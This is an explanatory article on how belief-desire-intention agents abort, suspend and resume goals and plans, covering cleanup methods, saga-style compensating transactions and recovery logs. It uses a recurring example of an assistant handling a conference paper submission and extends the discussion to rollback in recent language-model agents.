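# Aborting and suspending intentions with cleanup actions in BDI agents

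## How a BDI agent works, and what an interrupted plan leaves behind

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that decides what to do based on its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions play a role in human reasoning distinct from that of beliefs and desires. Engineers have since built BDI agents for air traffic management, space shuttle diagnosis and running telephone networks. Such an agent may have to drop or suspend a goal partway through a plan, when some of the plan's steps have already changed the world. To deal with these changes, researchers have developed cleanup methods, which are small programs that a designer attaches to a plan and the agent runs if the plan stops early.

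In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explained why a program needs intentions, using the example of a system that sequences aircraft for landing. The wind changes while the system is computing a sequence, and again while the aircraft are flying it. A system that followed decision theory would choose again after every change, which takes time, and conditions could change again before it finished. A conventional program would carry out its first choice even if that choice no longer made sense. Rao and Georgeff's compromise was to store the chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant happens. The intention comes with conditions for giving it up. Their sequencing agent, then on trial at Sydney airport, kept to a landing order until every aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

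### The parts of the agent

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three things called BDI: a philosophical account of people as planners, a formal logic, and a family of programming frameworks. Cleanup methods belong to the programming frameworks, where the terms have fairly concrete meanings.

An agent's beliefs are its information about its surroundings, other agents and itself, usually stored as a list of simple facts. A goal is a state that the agent is to bring about. An event is something that calls for a response. External events come from outside the agent, such as a sensor reading or a request from another agent, while internal events arise when a plan already under way needs a subgoal.

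A plan is a recipe, normally one that a programmer wrote in advance, and the agent's plans make up its plan library. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, list the usual components of a plan. A trigger names the event for which the plan is relevant. A precondition, also called the context condition, must hold when the agent picks the plan. The body contains the actions and subgoals. Some languages add an in-condition, which must hold for as long as the plan runs. A false in-condition is therefore a reason to stop the plan, whereas a precondition can become false without consequence once the plan has started.

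An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing, together with the partly executed plans for it. The program typically stores it as a stack. The plan for an external event forms the bottom of a new stack. When that plan reaches a subgoal, the agent chooses a plan for the subgoal, puts it on top, and continues from there. An agent can have several stacks at once, and Rao and Georgeff already allowed a stack to be suspended until some condition became true.

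All this happens in a loop of sensing, deliberating and acting. In the version in *BDI Agent Architectures*, by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, the agent collects new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans for the events, and executes one step of one intention before it starts again. Because the agent advances a step at a time, an instruction to stop can interrupt a plan at practically any point, but not partway through an action. Researchers in this field generally treat actions as atomic, meaning that an action always runs to its end once the agent has begun it.

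Since goals call for plans and plans contain further goals, together they form a goal-plan tree, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes as a standard abstraction across BDI platforms. The agent needs only one of the alternative plans below a goal, but it must complete every branch below the plan it chooses.

The default response to failure follows from this shape. When a plan fails, the agent tries another applicable plan for the same goal. When none is left, the goal fails, and the agent looks for an alternative one level up. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, give the example of a drone that has to fetch an object and has five plans for doing so. Three of them take different routes and require a working sensor and engine. If the sensor breaks on the way, the route plans no longer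 apply, and the agent falls back on a fourth plan, which is to return to base. (The fifth, for engine trouble, is to land and park.)

### Alice's paper

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, introduced a hypothetical office case that Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, later extended. Alice wants to publish a paper at an academic conference. She has a software assistant in the style of CALO, a research project from which Apple's Siri evolved, and she gives it the goal of supporting her submission. The assistant adopts a plan with five subgoals:

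1. Allocate a paper number, which her company uses for administration.
2. Track Alice's progress with the abstract.
3. Obtain clearance to publish.
4. Track Alice's progress with the paper.
5. Submit the paper according to company procedure.

The assistant pursues the subgoals in a fixed order, except that it may seek clearance and track the writing at the same time. To get clearance, it follows a separate plan in which it sends Alice's manager a request with the abstract and the conference details, waits for a response, and checks that the response is positive. If the manager says no, the plan fails. The goal-plan tree has the submission goal at its root, the submission plan below that goal, the five subgoals below the plan, and the clearance plan below the third subgoal.

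Suppose that Alice stops the assistant while it is waiting for the manager. The number and the abstract are done, clearance and the paper are under way, and submission has not begun. The assistant can easily end its own activity, including the waiting, by deleting the intention. But the company's registry still lists a number for a paper that may never exist, and the manager still has a pending request that somebody may spend time considering.

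The two tracking subgoals leave nothing comparable. Thangarajah and colleagues suppose, for simplicity, that the assistant can drop them, since they affect only its internal state. If Alice had spoken up before the request went out, only the paper number would have been left over, and if she had spoken up before the first step, nothing would have been. Whoever writes the cleanup has to allow for a stop at any of these points.

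### Drop, abort, fail, suspend, resume

Harland and colleagues define terms for the different ways a goal or plan can stop. To *drop* a goal or plan is to halt it and do nothing further. If the assistant drops Alice's submission goal during the wait, the registered number and the pending request remain.

Basic BDI systems dispose of intentions by dropping them. Rao and Georgeff's interpreter ends every cycle by discarding the intentions that have succeeded and those that have become impossible. Archibald and colleagues point out that the original rules of CAN, an abstract BDI language, do not distinguish these cases. One rule removes any intention that can take no further step, and afterwards there is no way to tell whether it finished or failed.

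Sometimes an agent can simply drop a goal. Harland and colleagues mention goals that have succeeded, goals that have become irrelevant, and emergencies that call for an urgent response. Irrelevance is a doubtful case. Alice's submission goal becomes irrelevant if she can no longer travel to the conference, yet they use it as an example of a goal that needs more than dropping. A better test is whether the plan has left anything that other people will have to deal with.

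An agent *aborts* a goal or plan when it halts it for good after running its cleanup. When Alice learns that she cannot attend, the assistant cancels the clearance request, notifies the registry that the paper number is obsolete, and stops pursuing the goal. Dropping is therefore the special case of aborting in which the cleanup is empty.

*Failure* occurs when, for example, the manager refuses clearance. The last step of the clearance plan fails, and the plan fails with it, but Alice still wants her paper published. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, failure reflects an inability to perform the task but leaves the need for it intact, so trying again is reasonable, whereas aborting removes the need and implies nothing about ability. The agent should therefore look for another plan after a failure but not after an aborted goal, or the assistant would look for another route to clearance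 for a paper that Alice has abandoned. Failure also starts low in the goal-plan tree, with an action or a subgoal that did not work, whereas the order to abort comes from above.

The contrast between "cannot" and "no longer wanted" fits goals better than plans. An agent can abort a plan because a better one has turned up, even though it still wants the goal as much as before.

Failure may also need cleanup. Harland and colleagues imagine a variant in which clearance fails because of a legal problem after someone has made travel reservations for the conference, so the assistant has to cancel them.

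To *suspend* a goal or plan is to run any cleanup the pause requires and then halt it, with the possibility of continuing later. In the example, Alice puts the paper on hold to attend to something more important. The assistant keeps the goal and its place in the submission plan. It also keeps the paper number, since the paper may still appear, but it withdraws the clearance request because company policy reserves clearance for work actively in progress. To *resume* a suspended goal or plan is to return it to execution after any preparation it needs. Here, the assistant must first send the manager a new clearance request. The pause therefore affects the manager, who receives a request, a withdrawal and a second request for the same paper.

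These definitions don't specify who decides or why. The agent may decide through its own deliberation, for instance when Alice asks for a new laptop and there is too little money for both that and the conference, or the decision may come from outside, as when Alice tells the agent to stop. Harland and colleagues take the decision as given and ask what the agent should do next.

### Why the agent cannot simply undo its steps

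A BDI agent deliberates while it acts, so when it stops partway through a plan, its actions have already changed the world. Harland and colleagues conclude that undoing those actions may be impossible, and that trying to undo them can itself have adverse effects. An offline planner does not have this problem while planning, because its plan is only a data structure until execution starts.

Recent work on agents that run on large language models examines the same problem in more detail. The older vocabulary carries over fairly directly; *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) equates a BDI agent's intentions with a present-day agent's active plans and queued tool calls. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides the state of such an agent into two layers, the agent's own context and the state of the world. The context is data, so the program can always cut it back to an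 earlier point. Actions on the world vary in how far they can be undone. Some have an exact inverse, like creating a file, which the agent can delete again. Others can only be partly made up for, as when an agent follows a mistaken email with a correction or cancels a booked ticket for a fee. A settled payment, or the deletion of the only copy of some data, can be neither undone nor made up for. A better planner does not remove these limits, since it still cannot unsend an email that has arrived.

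In Alice's case, rolling back only the inner layer would make things worse, because the manager would still have the request but the assistant would no longer believe it had sent one.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. The clearance request fails the last requirement as soon as it reaches the manager. The paper number may well fail the second, because the registry belongs to the company and the assistant's role is to notify it.

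Their experiments also illustrate the warning about adverse effects. In one, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed the same file, and restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. In another, removing a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that had been added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only the state before and after would not have detected the loss.

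Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools that language-model agents can call gives a rough count of how many actions are reversible. It places 333 tools in the lowest class, largely tools that only read. Of the other 203, the draft ratings put 31 in the class that permits exact restoration and 115 in the most severe class, which includes any message meant for outsiders. These ratings are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and in 67 of the 73 disagreements the reviewer chose a more severe class. The sample included all 31 tools rated as exactly restorable, and the review left only two tools in that class.

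In *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots*, Has, Groza and Pomarlan (2024) consider a simulated robot that is ordered to abort while cutting an onion. The cutting cannot be undone, so their system starts from the state of the kitchen at the moment of the order and searches for actions that bring every object into a safe state, rather than trying to restore the kitchen to its earlier state. Perishable food, for example, should end up in the fridge.

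Few current systems do anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, including those that only revert a stored fact inside the agent. Mechanisms for effects in the outside world were rarer.

Harland and colleagues therefore treat cleanup as further action. They call this forward recovery, a form of compensation that leaves matters in a stable state and, where possible, gets resources back. In Alice's case, the cleanup consists of two messages, one to the manager and one to the registry.

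## Compensation, from database transactions to agent goals

The idea of compensating for one action with another comes from databases. Database designers had to deal with half-finished transactions before anyone built a BDI agent, and their first solution was rollback.

### Rollback and long tasks

A database transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all have no effect. A bank transfer, for instance, takes 100 dollars out of one account and puts it into another. During the transfer, the database locks both accounts so that no other program can act on a half-finished result, and it records the old balances. If the program crashes after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the database restores the old balance, which is called a rollback. If both operations succeed, the transaction *commits*, which makes its changes permanent and releases the locks.

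Rollback is safe because of the locks. Nobody has seen the new balance, so nobody can have relied on it.

This arrangement works badly for long tasks. As Garcia-Molina and Salem pointed out in *SAGAS* (1987), a long-lived transaction holds on to parts of the database and delays the shorter, more common transactions that need them. Suppose Alice's assistant books her conference trip as a single transaction, and one step is to wait two days for her manager's approval. The airline would have to keep its record of the flight locked for those two days, and no other customer could buy a seat. *A Compensating Transaction Example in Twelve Notations* gives the same reason why traditional transactions are poorly suited to large volumes of slow business processes.

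Holding locks longer would not solve the whole problem. Butler writes in *Modelling and analysis of long running transactions* that some parts of a business transaction, such as messages to outside parties, are inherently impossible to undo.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed to split the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, which they called a saga. Each step locks only what it needs, commits as soon as it is done, and lets other people's transactions run before the next step begins. The designer also writes a compensating transaction for each step: C1 for T1, C2 for T2, and so on. The system then guarantees one of two histories:

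- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, for some j smaller than n

Either the whole saga completes, or the system compensates for every completed step, starting with the latest. The last step, Tn, needs no compensation because the saga is complete once it commits.

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, a formal language for describing kinds of transactions, derived this guarantee from rules about when each part may begin, commit or abort. In plain words, the main rules are these:

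- A step may begin only after the previous step has committed.
- If any step aborts, the saga aborts.
- If the saga aborts while a step is in progress, that step aborts too.
- A compensation may begin only if its own step has committed and the saga has aborted.
- If the saga aborts, the compensation for every committed step must commit.
- Compensations run in the reverse order of the steps.

When a saga aborts, rollback undoes only the step in progress, and compensations must run for the steps that have already committed. Suppose the saga aborts during T3. The database rolls back T3, and C3 never runs because T3 never committed. T1 and T2 did commit, so C2 runs and then C1, giving the history T1, T2, C2, C1. If the saga had aborted between T2 and T3, the history would have been the same, but there would have been nothing to roll back.

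A BDI agent cannot roll back an atomic action that is already under way, so if it is told to abort during its third action, it has three actions to compensate for.

The saga's guarantee assumes that every compensation will commit. If a crash interrupts a compensation inside a database, the system can run it again until it succeeds. Outside a database, somebody has to check that the assumption holds, because an airline, for example, can refuse a cancellation.

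### What compensation restores

Suppose Alice has a travel budget of $2,000, and her assistant books the trip as a saga of three steps. The third step fails because the hotel is full.

| Step | What happens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2,000 |
| T1 | Register for the conference, 400 | 1,600 |
| T2 | Buy a plane ticket, 600 | 1,000 |
| T3 | Book the hotel: fails | 1,000 |
| C2 | Cancel the ticket, for a fee of 120 | 1,480 |
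| C1 | Cancel the registration, for a fee of 50 | 1,830 |

The saga's guarantee holds, since Alice has neither a ticket nor a conference place, but 170 dollars are gone. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham's definition allows for this: a compensating transaction undoes the effects of its step "from a semantic point of view", but need not restore the state in which the step began.

Restoring that state is sometimes wrong. Suppose the flight had 12 free seats, the assistant bought one, and three other people each bought one before the assistant cancelled. The airline's count is now 8. If C2 restored the original 12, the airline would sell three seats twice. C2 has to add one seat to the current count, which gives 9.

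How good a compensation is depends on what the designer includes in the description of the world. Butler and Tony Hoare developed Compensating CSP, a language whose correctness criterion relies on assumptions about which compensations cancel which actions. C2 cancels T2 exactly if the description records only reservations, but not if it includes money. A proof that an aborted saga amounts to doing nothing therefore applies only to what is in the description, and a proof based on reservations alone doesn't account for the 170 dollars.

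Few such descriptions mention other people, either. Because each step commits immediately, one saga can read the partial results of another. If Alice's ticket was the last one on the plane, somebody else may have found the flight full and bought a train ticket. C2 puts the seat back on sale, but that traveller now has no reason to look again. Locks would have prevented this by making the traveller wait, possibly for two days. With sagas, the airline can keep selling tickets, but a traveller is occasionally misled. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people do with the information in the meantime.

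Delay can also cause a compensating action to take effect before the action it is meant to undo. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a page for software architects, describes a payment step that times out, so the saga refunds the customer, but the charge then goes through after the refund. The page recommends testing for this by delivering the compensating message before the original one and checking that the final state is still correct.

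### Going forward instead

Compensating for completed steps is called backward recovery. The alternative, forward recovery, resumes from the point of failure and completes the remaining steps. If the assistant's computer crashes after T2, the assistant may have no reason to cancel the ticket. It can restart, find in its records that T1 and T2 have committed, and go on to T3. A saga that always recovers this way needs no compensations, only a reliable record of its progress and steps that eventually succeed if repeated.

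(What Harland and colleagues call "forward recovery", cleanup through further action, counts as backward recovery in the vocabulary of sagas.)

A designer has to combine the two when some steps have no compensation. The arc42 page uses the term *pivot* for the point after which a saga can no longer turn back. Steps before the pivot need compensations, and steps after it need to be safe to repeat until they succeed. An irreversible action, such as a payout or an email, should therefore be the pivot or come after it. In Alice's case, the assistant should buy a non-refundable ticket only after it has booked the conference place and the hotel, both of which it can cancel.

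This ordering works well against crashes and full hotels, but less well when somebody changes their mind. Once the assistant has bought the non-refundable ticket, the saga can only go forward, even if Alice then decides to stay at home and no longer wants the booking completed. A designer who expects people to stop the agent would want the pivot to come as late as possible and the agent to tell its user before reaching it.

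### Compensating for some steps and not others

The original saga fails as a whole if any step fails. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham noted that it cannot retry a failed step, try an alternative, or ignore the failure, and they changed the rules one at a time to allow each of these.

They first distinguished vital steps from non-vital ones. When a non-vital step aborts, the saga no longer has to abort. Alice's trip can go ahead without a parking space at the airport, so the assistant can try to book one and move on if there is none.

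Next, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham let a single step be a small saga with several ways to succeed. *Alternative transactions* run at the same time, but only one may commit. *Contingency transactions* run one after another, each starting only if its predecessor has aborted. Contingency transactions closely resemble what a BDI agent does when it works through its plans for a goal. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham also saw that different ways of achieving the same thing often need different compensations, which matters for agents. Cancelling a flight differs from cancelling a train, so the system has to remember which one it booked.

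A further change was to give the last step a compensation too, so that a saga can be aborted even after all its steps have committed. The system then has to keep the information that the compensations need, which it would normally throw away on completion.

*Extending the Concept of Transaction Compensation* (Chessell, Butler and colleagues, 2002) describes *selective compensation*, in which a process can compensate for some of its completed activities and leave others standing. If the hotel is full but Alice could stay with a friend, the assistant has no reason to cancel her flight or her conference place. If she can no longer attend but wants the printed proceedings that came with her registration, the assistant should cancel the flight and keep the registration. A strict saga would cancel both the flight and the registration in either case. With selective compensation, somebody must decide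 what to keep, and this requires knowing what each step was for. A BDI agent's goal-plan tree contains that information, whereas a list of completed transactions does not.

### Intentions as transactions

An agent can use transactions without itself changing, for example when one of its plans includes a step that updates a database. Busetta, Bailey and Ramamohanarao (2003), in *A Reliable Computational Model for BDI Agents*, went further by making transactions the basis of how the agent carries out its intentions. They thought BDI systems of the time handled simultaneous activities, recovery and predictability poorly, and that programmers were making up for this by writing fault handling into individual plans. Their design has an upper layer, where the agent chooses goals and plans flexibly, and a lower layer, where established database technology executes the chosen actions with well-defined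 guarantees.

Their first prototype, a Java system called TOMAS, ran intentions as *nested transactions*. In a nested transaction, a parent starts child transactions, which may start children of their own. When a child commits, its parent and siblings can see its results, but the results become permanent only when the root transaction commits. If a child aborts, the system discards its changes and the parent can try something else. If the parent aborts, any child still running aborts too.

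This fits a goal-plan tree well. Suppose the assistant has two plans for getting Alice to the conference, by plane and by train, and the plane plan first sets aside 600 dollars in the company's budget database. If there are no seats, the plan fails. In an ordinary BDI agent, the train plan would then start with the 600 dollars still set aside, unless the programmer had included a step to release the money. If the plane plan runs as a child transaction, the database releases the money when the plan fails, and the train plan starts afresh. The same mechanism handles a crash of the agent itself. Busetta and colleagues also extended the model to teams, using transactions that span several agents.

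They built a second version of TOMAS in J2EE, a standard platform for business software, to show that their model suited systems that companies depend on. Both prototypes showed only that the model was feasible, a weaker result than a measured drop in failures.

Nested transactions have the drawback that sagas were meant to remove. Their results don't become permanent until the root transaction commits, and an intention may last for weeks. They also protect only the resources that take part in the transaction. These can include the company's budget database but not Alice's manager, who has received a request for clearance.

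Wang, Ramamohanarao and Unruh (2007), in *Utilizing BDI features for transactional agent execution*, used *open* nested transactions, in which a child's results become visible to everyone as soon as it commits. This removes the long wait but makes compensation necessary again. Their agent looks through its intention stack, reasons about the characteristics of the available plans, and can start a new plan before or while compensating for the failed one.

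Whether that is wise depends on what the two plans share. If Alice's first hotel turns out to be unsuitable, the assistant should book the second before cancelling the first, or she may end up with no room. If her budget covers only one hotel, the assistant has to cancel first. A saga fixes the order of compensation in advance, but a BDI agent can choose the order based on its beliefs.

### Compensation as a goal

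Starting in 2004, Amy Unruh, James Bailey and Kotagiri Ramamohanarao developed a scheme they called semantic compensation. It serves the same purpose as compensation in a saga, but the designer specifies a goal instead of a program. After a failure or cancellation, the agent finds a way to achieve that goal with whatever plans it has.

Suppose the assistant is paying for Alice's hotel when the payment system stops responding. Before deciding what to do next, the assistant pursues *stabilization goals*, which concern the immediate surroundings of the failed task. Here, a suitable goal would be that no payment is left pending on Alice's card. In a physical setting, it might be that the machine is switched off.

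*Strategy rules* then determine whether the agent tries the same task again, tries another way, or gives up and compensates, depending on what went wrong. If a payment system is briefly unavailable, the agent tries again. If a hotel is full, it tries a different one. If Alice has cancelled the trip, it gives up and compensates.

If the agent gives up, *compensation goals* deal with what it has already achieved. For the trip, they could be that Alice no longer has a ticket and is no longer registered. The assistant pursues these like any other goals. It might cancel the ticket on the airline's website, or write to the travel agency if the website is down.

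When compensation is stated as a goal, the agent can respond to a failure during cleanup as it usually responds to failure, by trying another plan, whereas the saga's rules forbid such failures. The same goal can serve whichever plan the agent used, so the designer need not revise the cleanup whenever someone adds a plan to the library. Repeating the cleanup is also less dangerous. A program that refunds 480 dollars and runs again after a crash pays 960. If the goal is instead that Alice should have no ticket, an agent that checks its beliefs first will find nothing to do the second time.

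The knowledge about failure is kept in a separate failure-handling component attached to each agent. The agent reports what has happened to its goals, and the component gives it new ones to pursue. Because they communicate in terms of goals, the component doesn't need to see how the agent carries out a task, so Unruh and colleagues could design it for agents of different architectures, BDI or not. The designer can also write and change the recovery knowledge separately from the agent's ordinary plans.

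*Separating Compensation Concerns and Programming them with Compensating Automata* (Colombo, 2012) makes a similar division for ordinary software. A compensation manager monitors the relevant events in a system, runs compensations when the system signals that they are needed, and then returns control. Colombo used it to program an industrial case that was difficult to handle with existing approaches to compensation.

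Because of this separation, the component may have no record that the plane plan had set aside money while the train plan had not, even though it can detect that the goal "get Alice to the conference" has failed. A compensation goal can be general enough to cover both plans, for example that nothing remains reserved for the trip, but the agent must then find out what is reserved. In 2007, Thangarajah and colleagues instead attached the cleanup to the plan, whose author knows exactly which steps come before the cleanup.

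### A log of what the agent has done

All of this requires the agent to have a record of what it did. A basic BDI agent loses that record when it deletes an intention after the goal has succeeded. The loss matters only if the success later has to be undone. Suppose the organisers cancel the conference a week after the assistant has booked the trip. The assistant has no intention left to abort and no goal in progress that could fail, but Alice still has a ticket, a room and a registration that she does not want.

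Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao (2009), in *Building more robust multi-agent systems using a log-based approach*, argued that agents should therefore keep a log of their execution as part of their basic architecture. The log lets an agent repair completed goals as well as those it is still pursuing. After the cancellation, the assistant can look up the completed travel goal, find the subgoals achieved along the way, and adopt their compensation goals. This corresponds to the modified saga that can abort after its last step, and both require the system to keep its records after completion.

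They also designed APLR, a language in which a developer describes how the agent should handle problems. A default method gives the agent some recovery behaviour from the start, and its responses become more refined as the developer adds knowledge. They implemented the approach by translating these descriptions into plan rules like those of 3APL, an existing agent programming language, which they extended with logging.

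A completed goal may be repairable only for a limited time. The assistant can get most of the ticket price back in the first week and perhaps nothing in the last week before the flight, and after the flight there is nothing left to cancel. The log records the purchase, but the agent needs current information to decide whether cancelling is still worthwhile. This is another reason to store a goal rather than a fixed sequence of steps, because the agent can then choose the steps when it knows the situation.

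### Agents built on language models

Both the saga and the scheme of Unruh and colleagues assume that the agent's tasks are known in advance. An agent built on a large language model often has no plan library. The model generates each tool call as it goes, so developers can't list the tasks T1 to Tn beforehand, let alone the compensating actions C1 to Cn. Several recent systems try to provide compensation under these conditions.

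Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to groups of language-model agents that plan together. It starts from the premise that the models check their own work unreliably and lose track of earlier information in long tasks. The system therefore stores the task's state outside the models, records which decisions depend on which, and uses separate validation agents to check the work. If a step fails, the system uses the recorded dependencies to work out what else the failure affects and which compensations to run. Language models do much of the work that a programmer would have done in 1987, including designing the log.

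Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems with many connected constraints. In one, relatives arrive at different times for Thanksgiving dinner, somebody has to collect them, somebody has to stay at home while the turkey is in the oven, and then a flight is late. Language models working alone frequently broke some of the constraints or failed to recover from the disruption, and SagaLLM did considerably better. These results are better evidence about repairing a plan than about reversing actions, because the problems involve scheduling, and a timetable, unlike a booked ticket, can be changed without charge.

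*STRATUS* (2025) is a group of language-model agents that detect, diagnose and fix faults in cloud services. It follows a rule called transactional no-regression. If an attempted repair leaves the service in a worse condition than before, the system undoes the agent's changes, and the agent can try something else. The agents can therefore experiment without doing lasting harm. On two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents, with several underlying models.

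Here, undo helps the agent succeed at its original task as well as clean up after a failure. But a cloud service suits undo unusually well, because much of its configuration consists of records that the agent can save beforehand and has the authority to write back. Those are two of the three conditions that Waghmare and Sufi set for exact restoration. An agent that repairs a service by sending messages to its customers could not restore the earlier state and try again.

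Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) designed *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* so that developers can add it to an existing agent without rewriting the agent. RAC attaches to extension points that most major agent frameworks already offer. According to WSO2, the software company where three of RAC's four creators work, RAC records the agent's actions in a recovery log and does not interfere while the agent works normally. If an action fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't help, RAC looks for an alternative. If there is none, it goes through the log in reverse order and runs a compensating action for each action that succeeded. The agent's own program then decides whether to start again, try another approach or report to the user.

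The sequence of retry, alternative and compensation is much like that of the strategy rules, and again a separate component works from a log. The main difference is that RAC reverses individual tool calls, whereas Unruh and colleagues gave the agent a goal and let it choose how to achieve it. Reversing calls is simpler and more predictable, and it suits an agent whose goals exist only as text in a prompt. But RAC's reverse pass compensates for every successful call, so it would cancel Alice's conference registration even if she could still use it.

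Perera and colleagues compared RAC with having a language model work out for itself how to recover from a failure. They used τ²-bench, where agents use tools to serve simulated customers, and REALM-Bench, a set of planning problems by Geng and Chang. On complex problems, they found RAC 1.5 to more than 8 times better in both time and the amount of text the models had to process. That is plausible, since looking up a compensation in a table takes less computation than reasoning one out.

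RAC's speed is of little use if its table of compensations is wrong. RAC can take compensations from a configuration file, from the descriptions that tools provide through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to tools), or from a language model. Somebody who knows the tool can write the configuration file with care. A language model can supply compensations for any tool, but it is hard to judge what can be reversed, as the many corrections to Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings show. If the model wrongly treats a cancellation as free or a message as retractable, its compensation will run without error but leave the problem in place.

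A guide on tianpan.co warns against recording the compensation in the log only after the action has succeeded. If the agent crashes between the two, the ticket exists but the log contains no instruction to cancel it. Recording the compensation first avoids this but creates a smaller problem, because the agent may crash before it buys the ticket and later try to cancel a ticket that does not exist. The compensation therefore has to be harmless when there is nothing to compensate for. It also has to be harmless when it runs twice, since the agent may retry a refund that seems to have failed but went through.

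## Abort methods attached to plans

Thangarajah and colleagues give each plan an optional *abort method*, a program that the agent runs to clean up when it aborts the plan. They modelled it on failure methods, which platforms such as JACK and SPARK run when a plan fails. If a plan has no abort method, the agent stops the plan and does nothing further.

An abort method can contain anything a plan body can, including subgoals. Alice's assistant can therefore treat "withdraw the clearance request" as a goal and choose a plan for it when the abort method runs, perhaps emailing the manager or submitting a form on the company's website.

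### The procedure

Goals and plans alternate in a goal-plan tree, so the procedure has a part for each, and each part calls the other.

To abort a plan, the agent does the following:

1. Abort every subgoal that the plan has started and that is still in progress. These are the plan's *active children*.
2. When no active children remain, run the plan's abort method.
3. Report to the goal above that the plan has failed.

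To abort a goal, it does the following:

1. Abort the plan it is currently running for the goal, if there is one.
2. When that plan has finished its cleanup, drop the goal.
3. Try no other plan for it.

The report of failure lets the agent reuse its ordinary response to failed plans. If the agent is aborting only the plan, it still wants the goal above it and so looks for another plan, which it doesn't do if it is aborting the goal too.

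Goals have no abort methods of their own. An agent acts on a goal only by running a plan, so anything that needs cleaning up came from a plan. A goal that is still waiting for a plan has left nothing to clean up. In a later account of goal life cycles, *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (2011), Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues have the agent simply drop such a goal.

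The order to abort a goal travels down the tree from that goal, because everything below it exists to serve it. The abort methods run from the bottom up. In the version by Harland and colleagues, the order also pauses all the work below the goal before any cleanup begins, so that the agent doesn't start a new step in one branch while cleaning up another.

The methods run in the opposite direction partly because a subplan runs as part of the plan above it. If the agent ended the upper plan first, the subplan would disappear with its cleanup unfinished. Another reason is that the lower steps often depend on something the upper plan has set up. For example, if the clearance request quotes the paper number and the assistant cancelled the number first, the manager would for a while have a request for a paper that the registry no longer listed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous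 Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) imposes a similar restriction on language-model agents, which are not allowed to compensate for a step while the effect of a dependent step still exists or could still occur.

The procedure doesn't define an order for cleaning up branches that run in parallel. If the order matters, the programmer has to move the cleanup of both branches into the abort method of the plan above them.

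### Alice cancels her submission

By the time Alice learns that she cannot attend the conference, the assistant has obtained a paper number and tracked the abstract. It is waiting for the manager's response and tracking the paper when she tells it to abort the submission goal.

The order passes from the submission goal to the submission plan, then to the two active subgoals, clearance and tracking, and then to the plan for each. Neither of these plans has an active child, so cleanup starts with them. The assistant runs the clearance plan's abort method, which withdraws the request. The tracking plan has no abort method, so it stops. Both plans report failure to their goals, and the assistant drops the goals without looking for alternatives.

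The submission plan now has no active children, so its own abort method runs and notifies the registry that the paper number is obsolete. The plan reports failure to the submission goal, and the assistant drops that goal too.

The abort would still be delayed if the designer wrote the wait as an action, because an action always runs to its end and this one would not end until the manager replied. In their formal version, Harland and colleagues instead write the wait as a condition that blocks the next step. The assistant can abandon a blocked plan at any time.

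### A promotion midway

Harland and colleagues also consider what happens if Alice is promoted while she is writing. Senior employees do not need their manager's clearance and only have to register a form. The clearance plan's in-condition no longer holds after the promotion, so the assistant aborts the plan but keeps the goal.

The assistant runs the same abort method as before and withdraws the request. The plan's failure then passes to the clearance goal, which is still active this time, so the assistant looks for another plan and finds the one for senior employees. It registers the form, which achieves the clearance goal, and continues with the submission. It keeps tracking Alice's writing throughout, because that branch is outside the aborted plan.

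In the 2007 version of the case, the company changes its policy and people at Alice's level receive clearance automatically. The assistant again withdraws the request, but it needs no further plan because the goal has already been achieved.

The same abort method works in all three cases because nobody needs the old request in any of them. The submission plan's method can create unnecessary work. If the assistant aborts that plan because it has found a better way to submit the same paper, the method cancels the paper number, and the new plan has to apply for another. Harland and colleagues note that an abort method can examine the circumstances and act accordingly. Here it could check whether the submission goal is still active and, if so, keep the number. The new plan would then have to handle the case where a number already exists.

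### When an agent should abort

Thangarajah and colleagues describe three situations in which an agent should consider aborting something.

One reason to abort a plan is that outside events can settle a goal while the agent is still working on it. In an example from their 2011 paper, a rescue robot called Alpha is on its way to help another robot, Bravo, carry a survivor to the base. The journey takes too long, and Bravo reports that the survivor is already there. Alpha should abort its plan and go back to searching its own area.

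In the 2007 and 2011 papers, the agent runs a plan's abort methods if the goal's success or failure condition becomes true while the plan is in progress. In the later article, Harland and colleagues let the agent abandon the plan without cleanup when its goal succeeds. They call this generally harmless and leave finding the exceptions to future work. The change of company policy looks like an exception, because the manager would still have a request that no longer served any purpose. The earlier rule seems the better default, because it doesn't affect plans without abort methods, and anyone who wrote an abort method presumably expected that stopping the plan suddenly would leave something to clean up.

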